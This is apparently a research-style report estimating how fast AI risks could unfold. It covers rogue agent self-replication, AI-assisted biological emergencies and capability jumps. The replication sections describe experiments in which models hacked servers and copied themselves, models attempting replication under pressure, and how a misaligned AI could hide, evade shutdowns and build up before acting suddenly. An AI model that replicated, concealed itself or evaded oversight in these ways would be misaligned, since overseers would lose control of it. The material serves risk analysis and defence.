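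Results from 2026 are much stronger. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could break into a server and leave a working copy of an AI there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% between August 2025 and March 2026. The Claude and OpenAI models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model instead. But Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that fits on a single data-centre chip, copied itself in 33% of runs. All of these rates exclude runs in which the model refused, and the servers were easy targets with no defences.

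*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which GLM-5.2 (another open-weight model) and stronger models completed the whole process. *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the researchers had removed some security measures for these tests. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If these smaller models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

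A review from October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), still calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. It bases this on two studies from 2025, one of them RepliBench, so it is weak evidence about the newest models. But its main criticism, that nobody has shown agents replicating for long while also gathering resources and avoiding detection, applies to the newer experiments too. Copying is only one part of METR's loop, and the other parts probably determine how fast a population grows.

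Developers have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic removed it from the abilities that trigger a stricter level of safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay a release.

### A simple growth model

Suppose each copy earns *r* dollars a day, costs *c* dollars a day to run and spends everything it earns on running copies. A population of *N* copies then earns *Nr* dollars, which pays for *Nr/c* copies the next day. The population multiplies by *r/c* each day, so

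doubling time in days = ln 2 ÷ ln(*r/c*)

| *r/c* | Doubling time | From 100 copies to 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 70 days | About 2½ years |
| 1.05 | 14 days | 189 days |
| 1.1 | 7.3 days | 97 days |
| 1.5 | 1.7 days | 23 days |
| 2 | 1 day | 13 days |

How fast the population grows depends heavily on the agents' profit margin. Agents that earn 1% more than they cost would need years to become numerous, while agents that earn twice their cost would need two weeks. If agents earn 10% less than they cost, the population halves about every week.

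The model assumes that agents can spend today's earnings tomorrow. But real customers often pay monthly, and fraudsters have to launder what they take before they can spend it. If money takes a month to come back, the population multiplies by *r/c* once a month. At *r/c* = 1.1, it then doubles every 7.3 months rather than every 7.3 days, and takes about eight years to grow from 100 copies to a million.

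A 10% daily margin, if reinvested, would also turn one dollar into more than a quadrillion within a year. Agents might earn that much for a few weeks, while they are few and the easiest victims are still available, but the margin would shrink as they multiplied. They would have to share the same customers and victims, which would lower *r*, and bid against each other for chips, which would raise *c*. Once *r* had fallen to *c*, each copy would earn just enough to keep itself running, and growth would stop.

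### Income

METR estimated that rogue agents could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5% of the market in business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a company's executives or suppliers. If they made $300 million a year and each copy cost $50 a day to run, they could pay for about 16,000 copies. A million copies would cost about $18 billion a year. That is nearly half of Anthropic's annualized spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

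One huge theft could pay for a lot of growth at once. The $6.3 billion that hackers took from Binance in October 2026 would pay to run a million copies for about four months, if the thieves could spend it. To keep that many running, the agents would need another such theft before the money ran out, and exchanges would be on guard by then.

Honest work would probably pay worse than fraud. Rogue agents would have to compete with ordinary AI agents that anybody can rent, and competition pushes the price of work down towards the cost of running an agent. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that agents could soon work more hours than all US knowledge workers combined, so competition may be fierce. Rogue agents would also have extra costs, such as paying middlemen to open accounts. They might still make good money if their model were better than anything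 on the market, but that lead wouldn't last long. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models trail closed ones by only six to seven months in hacking ability.

### Chips

Li and Bye also estimate a ceiling on the population. They estimated the future supply of AI chips from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits chip production. The computing power produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models, or billions based on cheaper ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound for cheap models at nearly two billion.

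If the total for top models were 100 million, a million rogue copies would need 1% of it. At a 10% daily margin, they would need all of it seven weeks later. No population could keep up that pace, because other people own the chips and want to use them. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for the text that models process and produce appears to be growing much faster than supply. Rogue agents would have to outbid other customers, and their costs would rise well before they had rented a large share of the world's chips.

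The capacity to run agents, which limits how large a rogue population can get, grew 4.6-fold in a year, doubling about every five and a half months (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). A rogue population that held a steady share of the world's chips would grow at the same rate, taking 23 times as long to double as one that doubles in a week.

The type of chip also matters. A frontier model has to be spread over a dozen or more data-centre chips, which exchange data constantly as it runs. For this reason, Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* counts memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed. A thousand gaming computers scattered across the internet might have plenty of raw speed but still run a frontier model very slowly. Once a group of chips has loaded the weights, however, it can serve many agents at once, so ten new agents don't need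 ten more terabytes of memory.

Most suitable chips are also in a few places. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) report that 72% of global computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. A rogue population that wanted millions of copies of a frontier model would almost have to run many of them in one of these two countries, where the authorities could reach the data centres.

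### Identity checks and shutdowns

Before renting a chip, an agent needs an account and a way to pay. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that models could navigate cloud companies' websites and handle cryptocurrency, but could not pass its simulated identity check. It expected them to do much better on the check as image generators improved. A human accomplice could also pass the check for them. So identity checks will probably slow rogue agents and raise their costs, but not stop them altogether.

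Cloud companies can also close accounts that look suspicious. If they shut down a fraction *s* of the copies each day before those copies have earned anything, the population multiplies by (*r/c*)(1 − *s*) each day. To stop growth, they would have to shut down just over 9% of copies a day at *r/c* = 1.1, and half at *r/c* = 2. Shutdowns therefore work best against agents that barely cover their costs, which is another reason to make fraud less profitable.

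Eliminating the population would be much harder than stopping its growth. Air and colleagues point out that nobody can contain self-spreading agents at a single point, because every copy has to be disabled. If defenders removed 99% of a population that doubles every 7.3 days and then relaxed, it would regain its old size in about seven weeks. The agents could thus become practically impossible to eradicate while they were still too few to do much damage. Even then, governments could keep their numbers down for years, much as they do with other kinds of organised crime.

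### Growth on stolen machines

Agents that take over other people's machines don't have to pay for them, so they have almost no costs. Income hardly affects their growth, which is limited by the number of vulnerable machines.

In the quickest demonstration so far, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on one server, and it spread to three more servers on three continents, with each new copy attacking the next server. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. If every copy made an attempt every 54 minutes and a third of the attempts succeeded, the population would double about every 2.2 hours and could grow from 100 copies to a million in 29 hours.

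That calculation holds only if there are a million poorly defended servers, each with a powerful, unmonitored AI chip. So many very probably don't exist. In a larger set of runs with another Qwen model, the success rate also fell along the chain, from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third. The targets differed, so the later ones may have been harder.

Cheap internet-connected devices are far more numerous. Zhou and Freeman think small models may be months away from spreading across devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes, with a doubling time of days. If they doubled every three days, 100 copies would become a million in 40 days. Nobody could shut them off from a central point, and unlike an ordinary worm, they could work out how to use unfamiliar devices. But these would be small models on slow hardware, so a million of them might be less dangerous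 than a few thousand copies of a frontier model.

### A burst inside a data centre

A population of rogue agents could grow fastest on hardware the agents already control. In a developer's own data centre, the model weights are nearby, the chips are already running, and the agents don't have to pay to use them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that AI agents might set up an unauthorised deployment inside the company that built them, or plant malicious software that leads to uncontrolled scaling on its servers.

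Rogue agents wouldn't need a grand plan to seek more computing power. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses a study of whether AIs can start rogue deployments inside AI companies, says that companies train models to pursue their assigned problems very aggressively, and extra computing power helps with that. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines.

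By a rough estimate, rogue AI agents could fill a large data centre in just over an hour. Epoch AI lists a data centre in New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, with the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If a frontier model needs 20 such chips, the site could hold 35,000 loaded copies. Inside a data centre, a terabyte takes 80 seconds to cross a 100-gigabit connection, and the model then takes a few minutes to start. If the number of loaded copies doubled every five minutes, they would fill the site in about 75 minutes. At 30 agents per copy, there would be about a million agents. If the chips were already running the model for customers, the agents could skip the copying and send the model more requests.

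Rogue agents would be unlikely to get all the chips at the site, because scheduling software allocates them and seizing busy ones would interrupt customers or training runs, which staff would notice quickly. Agents that used only an idle 1% of the chips would attract less attention. They would fill those chips in about 40 minutes and still number about 10,000.

People would struggle to respond in time. When OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to start stopping the test, several times as long as this burst would take. If staff followed OpenAI's new 30-minute rule and the alarm sounded when one copy was loaded, there would be 64 loaded copies by the deadline, a much more manageable number.

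The burst would be easier to end than a dispersed population, because one company controls the power and the network connections. It would become much more dangerous if the agents also copied their weights out. A strict cap on outgoing data would give staff days or weeks to prevent that, even if the burst lasted an hour. During that hour, the agents might also sabotage safety research or attack other organisations from the data centre, and switching off the chips would not undo the damage.

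### Hidden build-up and sudden action

All of these estimates assume that defenders could watch the agents multiply. In the model with a 10% daily margin, defenders who first noticed the agents at 100,000 copies would have 24 days before there were a million. A capable, misaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve) might not give them that time. It would have good reason to expect a crackdown if it grew openly, so it could stay small, avoid notice, collect money and access to machines, and act only when it was confident of winning. If it spent a year preparing this way, defenders might see only the last few hours.

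Rogue AI agents might be able to hide, which is a serious objection to the view that people would have weeks of warning about a rogue population. The usual reply is that hiding takes resources and leaves traces.

The cost of secrecy matters a great deal when margins are thin. If secrecy adds 10% to the cost of running each copy, a population with *r/c* = 1.1 stops growing. At *r/c* = 1.5, a 20% increase lengthens the doubling time from 1.7 days to 3.1. Waiting also weakens the AI's position, because software companies keep fixing the flaws it was planning to exploit, and defenders get better models while its own weights stay the same.

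Traces accumulate with the number of copies and how long they run. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per day of making a slip that exposes the whole group. A population that grows to a million copies at *r/c* = 1.1 accumulates about 11 million copy-days on the way, so it would make about 11 such slips on average. The chance that it makes none is about one in 60,000. At *r/c* = 2, it reaches a million copies after only two million copy-days and has a 14% chance of staying hidden. But a group that stays at 1,000 copies for a year accumulates 365,000 copy-days and has a 69% chance of staying hidden.

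The one-in-a-million figure is only a guess, and a single slip might expose one cluster rather than the whole group. Still, at any plausible rate, a small group would be much easier to hide than a large one. A million agents funded by fraud would have to take billions of dollars from victims who complain to their banks and the police. Epoch AI's polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident, which is weak evidence that no such population exists yet. A thousand agents would be far too few to affect a national poll.

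Traces also help only if somebody investigates them. OpenAI's staff saw agents using a shared message board in May but didn't understand the danger until July. Human spies typically stay undetected in a network for about four months, and an AI that could read a company's security logs might stay hidden longer.

The reply counters the idea of a huge hidden population, but not of a small one that prepares to grow suddenly. A few hundred agents could spend months breaking into a large data centre, or gaining access to thousands of servers without yet using them, and then multiply within an hour or a day. Defenders would see little growth before that, so their best chance would be to notice the preparations, which look much like an ordinary intrusion.

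An AI might not need to multiply in secret if customers and developers were already running millions of copies of it legitimately and openly. The AI would only have to hide its intentions, which counting chips or accounts would not reveal. Once the developer recognised the problem, it could switch off the copies on its own servers within minutes, but it could not recall an open-weight model that thousands of companies were running themselves.

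## How a biological emergency involving AI would unfold over time

Rogue agents need chips to multiply, but a virus needs only people who have no immunity to it. In a biological emergency involving AI, somebody uses an AI model to help make a disease agent or a toxin and then releases it. The model plays little part after that, so the speed of the emergency depends on biology and on health services. If the agent is contagious, the event has five stages:

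- Preparation: the attackers learn what they need to know and make the agent.
- Release: the agent reaches its first victims.
- Silent spread: infected people infect others before anybody recognises an outbreak.
- Detection: doctors or laboratories notice the outbreak and identify its cause.
- Wide epidemic: the disease spreads through many regions or countries.

AI could shorten preparation the most. Release is already brief. No model can make an infected person infectious sooner, so AI could speed up the spread only by helping someone make a more contagious agent. AI could also speed up detection, which would help defenders.

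### AI's effect on preparation

Preparation can take years and still fail. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its work on biological weapons in the early 1990s caused no known deaths.

The best evidence on whether AI would help such people comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. All could search the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The people who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

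Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. The AI group showed some signs of a smaller benefit, finishing one core task about six days sooner and tending to get further through the steps of every task. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the data are consistent with anything from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

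The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The models it tested are now well over a year old, and trained scientists might get more out of a model than novices do, because they can spot its mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

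An eight-week trial also can't show how long the people who failed would have needed to succeed. Saving six days would hardly matter in a project that takes a year. AI would make a much bigger difference if it helped people complete, even slowly, projects that would otherwise never have succeeded.

Developers' assessments in 2026 are more worrying than the trial. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher level, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this judgment much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced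 attackers. OpenAI has a level similar to CB-1, called High, which it first applied to a model in July 2025.

Anthropic again judged that its November model, Mythos 5.2, fell short of CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* points out that Anthropic adds safeguards before a model clearly crosses the higher level, so the exact verdict may matter less than it seems.

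These levels describe whom a model could help and with what, but they don't measure how many weeks that help would save. They are consistent with the trial's results, because the trial tested older models and its participants had less training than CB-1 assumes.

An attack is also easiest to stop during preparation, since nobody has fallen ill yet. A developer might notice a customer's questions, ban the account and call the police months before the attackers release the pathogen. If the attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer can't see what they ask, and the attack may go unnoticed until someone falls ill.

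### The arithmetic of an epidemic

Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is by its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects. *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* explains that the speed of an epidemic depends on both *R* and the generation interval, the time between a person becoming infected and infecting someone else.

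If the generation interval is *T* days, new infections multiply by *R* every *T* days, and therefore by *R* to the power *t*/*T* in *t* days. Setting this equal to 2 gives

doubling time = *T* × ln 2 ÷ ln *R*

For a generation interval of five days:

| *R* | Doubling time | From one case to 100,000 | Growth in one week | Share of infections to prevent to stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.8 days | 63 days | 3.6-fold | 60% |
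| 1.5 | 8.5 days | 142 days | 1.8-fold | 33% |
| 1.1 | 36 days | About 20 months | 1.1-fold | 9% |

At *R* = 2.5, governments that spent a week agreeing on a response would face an outbreak more than three times as large as when they started. Measures that cut *R* to 1.5, such as isolating the sick, would more than double the time available for the rest of the response. If the generation interval were 15 days, every time in the second and third columns would be three times as long.

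The formula assumes that every generation interval equals the average, as does *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*. But some people pass a disease on within a day or two and others after more than a week. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* shows that the link between *R* and the growth rate depends strongly on this variation. The quickest transmissions start new chains early, so a growing epidemic doubles faster than the formula predicts. If the intervals vary very widely (following an exponential distribution), the doubling time at *R* = 2.5 is 2.3 days rather than the 3.8 days the formula gives.

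A deliberate release could also skip the slow start. If it infected 1,000 people on the first day, the outbreak would reach 100,000 in about 25 days at *R* = 2.5. But an outbreak that starts from one person often dies out by chance, and all epidemics slow as people become immune or more careful.

The incubation period, the time from infection to the first symptoms, isn't in the formula, but it matters because it hides how far the disease has spread. If the incubation period is ten days and infections double every 3.8 days, about six times as many people may have been infected as have fallen ill, even if doctors recognise every patient. If people are infectious before they feel sick, as they often are with COVID-19, isolating patients comes too late to prevent some of the spread.

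### How long past outbreaks went unnoticed

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) must notify it of events that might become international emergencies, but they can't report an outbreak that nobody has recognised. The time this takes has varied a great deal:

| Outbreak | First known case | Recognition | International alert | Declared emergency | First case to declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
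| Ebola, West Africa | December 2013 | March 2014 | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | More than 7 months |
| COVID-19 | Early December 2019 | Late December 2019 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | About 8 weeks |
| Bundibugyo, Central Africa | 24 April 2026 | 14 May 2026 | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 23 days |

Bundibugyo virus causes a form of Ebola disease. According to WHO (2026), the first known patient in the latest outbreak was a health worker in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). WHO received an alert about an unknown illness with high mortality on 5 May. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) reports that 20 days passed between the health worker's first symptoms and the first positive laboratory result.

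WHO's director-general declared an emergency three days after the positive result, without first convening the usual expert committee. According to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat*, no director-general had done this before. But in 2014, WHO took four and a half months to go from alert to declaration, so politics and procedure can cause longer delays than laboratory testing.

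But the 23 days in the table leave out most of the undetected spread. Reuters' *Ebola likely circulating in Congo for 2 months, outbreak to grow* (2026) reports that, by 20 May, WHO thought the outbreak had probably begun two months earlier. If so, the virus had been spreading for about six weeks when the alert came. Uganda confirmed an imported case on 15 May, the day DRC declared the outbreak, and another the next day in a traveller with no apparent link to the first.

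Samples collected on 5 May came back negative because the provincial laboratory's standard Ebola test can't detect the Bundibugyo virus, according to *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026). A test that could detect it might have shortened the delay by nine days. Fighting in the region also held up investigators and samples, and the early symptoms resemble those of malaria.

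Even after detection, nobody knew how large the outbreak was. In *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus*, McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026) estimated that between 280 and 2,520 people in DRC had caught the disease by 27 May. They assumed doubling times of 7, 10 or 14 days because the data were too poor to measure the actual doubling time.

A deliberate release might be detected sooner in a city with good laboratories. But standard tests could miss a new or altered agent, and doctors might at first mistake the illness it causes for a common one.

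### Finding an outbreak sooner

Infected people often shed a virus into the sewers whether or not they see a doctor, so wastewater can reveal an outbreak before hospitals do. Most monitoring looks for particular known viruses and would miss a new one. CASPER, an American network, instead sequences all the genetic material in a sample. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* presents CASPER's data from 1,206 samples taken at 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. The results followed the known trends in COVID-19, influenza and another common respiratory virus, which suggests that the method works for diseases that are already widespread, although detecting a rare and unfamiliar virus is harder.

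The US national wastewater system detected a new COVID-19 variant in several states within weeks of the variant's first identification in August 2023, according to *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024*. Laboratories already knew what to look for, so this case doesn't show how much warning the system would give of a new disease.

No new pandemic has yet put these networks to the test, so any figure for the time gained is a guess. Suppose wastewater monitoring finds an outbreak at a quarter of the size at which hospitals would have noticed it. That is two doublings earlier, or about eight days at *R* = 2.5 and 17 days at *R* = 1.5. If collecting, sequencing and interpreting the sample takes five days longer than diagnosing a patient, only three of the eight days remain, but 12 of the 17. **Fast laboratory work therefore matters most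 for the fastest diseases.**

Limited coverage also reduces the benefit. CASPER's sites serve 13 million people, about 4% of the US population, so an outbreak could grow for weeks elsewhere before reaching an area they cover. Sewage monitoring also works poorly where homes aren't connected to sewers.

Better use of ordinary reports might help in those places. Bhadelia and colleagues run BEACON, a programme that uses AI to help search for early reports of disease. In the weeks before the Bundibugyo outbreak came to light, it picked up four suspicious illnesses or clusters in the wider region, the first on 9 March. Initial test results were negative or unpublished, and no public report established the cause. Nobody has shown that any of the four were part of the outbreak. Bhadelia and colleagues note that undiagnosed clusters that die out are common in the region, so officials who treated each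 one as the start of an epidemic would raise many false alarms. But they could follow up negative results with broader tests, which takes far fewer resources than declaring an emergency.

### Agents that do not spread between people

Toxins and non-contagious agents have no doubling time. The number of people harmed depends on how many the release reaches, and the harm may peak within days, or within hours for a fast-acting toxin. In 2001, letters containing anthrax sent to American news organisations and politicians caused 22 known cases and five deaths over about two months. None of the victims caught the disease from another patient.

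Such an attack can harm its victims irreversibly before investigators know what happened. Only local doctors are likely to reach victims while treatment still works. Foreign governments could send medicines if there were too many victims for the local supply. Warning other countries would also be valuable if the attackers had more of the agent, because they might release it there next.

### When an epidemic becomes irreversible

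Nobody can take back a contagious agent after its release, but health services can still stop it by keeping *R*, the average number of people each case infects, below 1. How long they have depends on the disease. In 2003, SARS reached almost 30 countries and infected about 8,000 people, yet governments contained it within months, largely because patients were most infectious when visibly ill. COVID-19 often spread before symptoms appeared, and it was probably beyond global containment within a few weeks of the first international alert, if not before.

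The Bundibugyo outbreak falls between these cases. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) gives 2,124 confirmed cases by 15 July. WHO had counted 5,794 by 26 August, a doubling time of about 29 days. By 2 December the total was 12,550, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and the doubling time had lengthened to about 88 days. New confirmed cases fell from an average of 87 a day in the first period to 69 a day in the second. The epidemic had stopped accelerating, but WHO still found active transmission in 44 health zones, and health workers were following up only 79–84% of patients' contacts, against a target of 95%.

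More than six months after the declaration, governments could still make a large difference by sending staff, money and equipment. Continued spread was not inevitable. Uganda had 19 confirmed cases by mid-June but no new ones between 21 June and WHO's July report.

Vaccines arrived much too late to prevent early growth. The first human trial of a Bundibugyo vaccine launched 57 days after WHO declared the emergency, according to the University of Oxford's *World's first Phase I Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine trial launched* (2026). The first volunteer received a dose on 24 July, according to *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* from IPPS, an international secretariat that tracks pandemic preparedness. If nothing slowed it, an outbreak with a doubling time of 3.8 days would grow about 34,000-fold in 57 days, and one with a doubling time of 8.5 days would grow about a hundredfold.

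Proving that a vaccine works takes longer still. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), from a coalition that funds vaccine development, reports that the Oxford vaccine entered a trial of its effectiveness on 30 November, 199 days after DRC declared the outbreak and 140 days after the first human trial began. AI might speed up vaccine design, but most of this delay came after the vaccine had been designed. Britain began vaccinating the public against COVID-19 about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast.

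Preparation can remove much of this delay if the agent is familiar. When a different Ebola virus broke out in Uganda in 2025, a vaccine trial began four days after the government announced the first death, MyJoyOnline reported. No vaccine against that virus had been approved, but a candidate was ready to test. There might be no candidate vaccine for a new agent made with AI's help, and governments would then have to hold down *R* by other means for most of a year.

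## How quickly capability jumps arise and come to light

How much AI could help a biological attacker depends on what the newest models can do, which even their developers don't fully know when training ends. A capability jump is a gain in what AI can do that is larger or comes earlier than its developers or governments expected. The gain itself harms nobody, but defences take months or years to adapt, and that work can't start until people know about the new ability.

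A jump has four dates:

- when a model gains the ability
- when its developer notices
- when a government learns of it
- when the public or a rival learns of it

The date an ability arises is nearly always uncertain, because the ability can build up over months of training while the developer tests for it only occasionally. The date it becomes public is the easiest to establish, since there is usually an announcement or a leak.

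### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies, according to Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026). The model was unusually good at hacking. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that it scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in real software, against 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview therefore failed about half as often as a model only two months older.

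*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), published on the day Anthropic announced the model, describes what the company had found "over the past month", so Anthropic was studying the model's hacking ability by early March at the latest. Outsiders learned of the model in late March, when a draft of the announcement leaked. Anthropic said at the launch that it had been discussing the model with US officials, but did not say when those discussions began.

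About a month from discovery to publication is quick. Anthropic wanted software companies to use the time after publication to fix flaws in their software before other people had similar models. Just under five months later, on 1 September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI sets that level itself, so the date is only a rough guide to when it caught up with Anthropic. If open-weight models trail by the six to seven months that Epoch AI estimates, anybody could have downloaded a model with Mythos Preview's hacking ability by October or November.

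Official warnings gave a similar timescale. In June, intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems were on a timeline of months rather than years. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes their statement. In late August, more than 100 companies said that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). By then, nearly five months had passed since Mythos Preview was announced, so anyone who waited for the companies' letter had missed most of the time available to prepare.

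### Weaknesses in internet cryptography

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found these "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so the jump was in AI's ability to find them. The companies said they had promptly told the US government, but they are keeping the exact dates and their methods secret.

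Press reports fill in part of the sequence:

- Summer: the companies begin private talks with the US government about their progress.
- 28 July: Anthropic publishes two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. Neither affects any system in use.
- 30 November: Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on the new standards that are meant to withstand quantum computers.
- 2 December: the NSA urges the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those new standards, because AI companies have found problems in cryptography now in use.
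- 3 December: Britain's NCSC confirms that this second discovery is new, valid and separate from Anthropic's attack of 30 November.
- 5 December: Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that the discoveries are theirs.

The only source for the summer date is VandeHei (2026), *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The public heard between ten weeks and five and a half months after the talks began, depending on when in the summer they started. But VandeHei says the talks were about faster-than-expected progress on the relevant mathematics, so the companies may have found the particular weaknesses they announced in December some time after the talks began.

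The discoveries may have been quick. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to do the research behind one of the July attacks, which was on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. If the later discoveries took a similar amount of time, almost all of the delay before the public learned of them was by choice.

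There were good reasons to wait. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause it, though it's unclear whether all of them did. Secrecy protected everyone from imitators for a while, but it also meant that most organisations didn't hurry. The NSA ended the secrecy sooner than even the companies expected.

Replacing cryptography takes years. An executive order in June gave US agencies until 2030 or 2031 to switch their most important systems and until 2035 to switch the rest (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their switch in the first half of 2027. The NCSC has kept its 2030 date for the highest-priority systems, although it estimates that about 70% of British internet traffic already has the newer protection (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption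 threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

Some of the harm may already be under way. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now, to decrypt when they can. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule for this. Suppose data must stay secret for *x* years, the switch to new cryptography takes *y* years, and a practical attack is *z* years away. Some secrets will then come out too early if

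*x* + *y* > *z*

If a hospital must protect its records for 20 years and needs three years to switch to new encryption, an attack at any time in the next 23 years exposes some of them. Once a spy has copied an encrypted message, it is too late for the switch to protect it, even if nobody can read it until the 2030s.

### DeepSeek R1

A jump can also surprise a government because it happens in another country. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, which worked through a problem at length before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests, and OpenAI had released the first version of o1 only four months earlier. On 27 January, the chip company Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, about 17%, as investors wondered whether AI needed as many chips as they had thought.

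The surprise came despite public evidence of DeepSeek's progress. DeepSeek had put a preview of R1 online on 20 November 2024, with test results close to those of OpenAI's preview. In late December it published the model on which it built R1 and reported that the final training run had cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. Investors reacted nearly ten weeks after the first public sign. Governments could have noticed in November if they had been paying attention, and they would have learned nothing from a hotline that they couldn't read on DeepSeek's website. After 20 January, governments could no longer limit who had the model.

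### A trend that became public nine months late

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Later training, much of it reinforcement learning, teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen.

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) on 22 November. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. After the trend changed in February, it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

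So outsiders saw the change about nine months after it began. OpenAI could measure each model's loss as it trained, but its researchers would have needed several models to be sure the trend had changed. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that competitors can tell from the figures where the company stands. METR met the same obstacle when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

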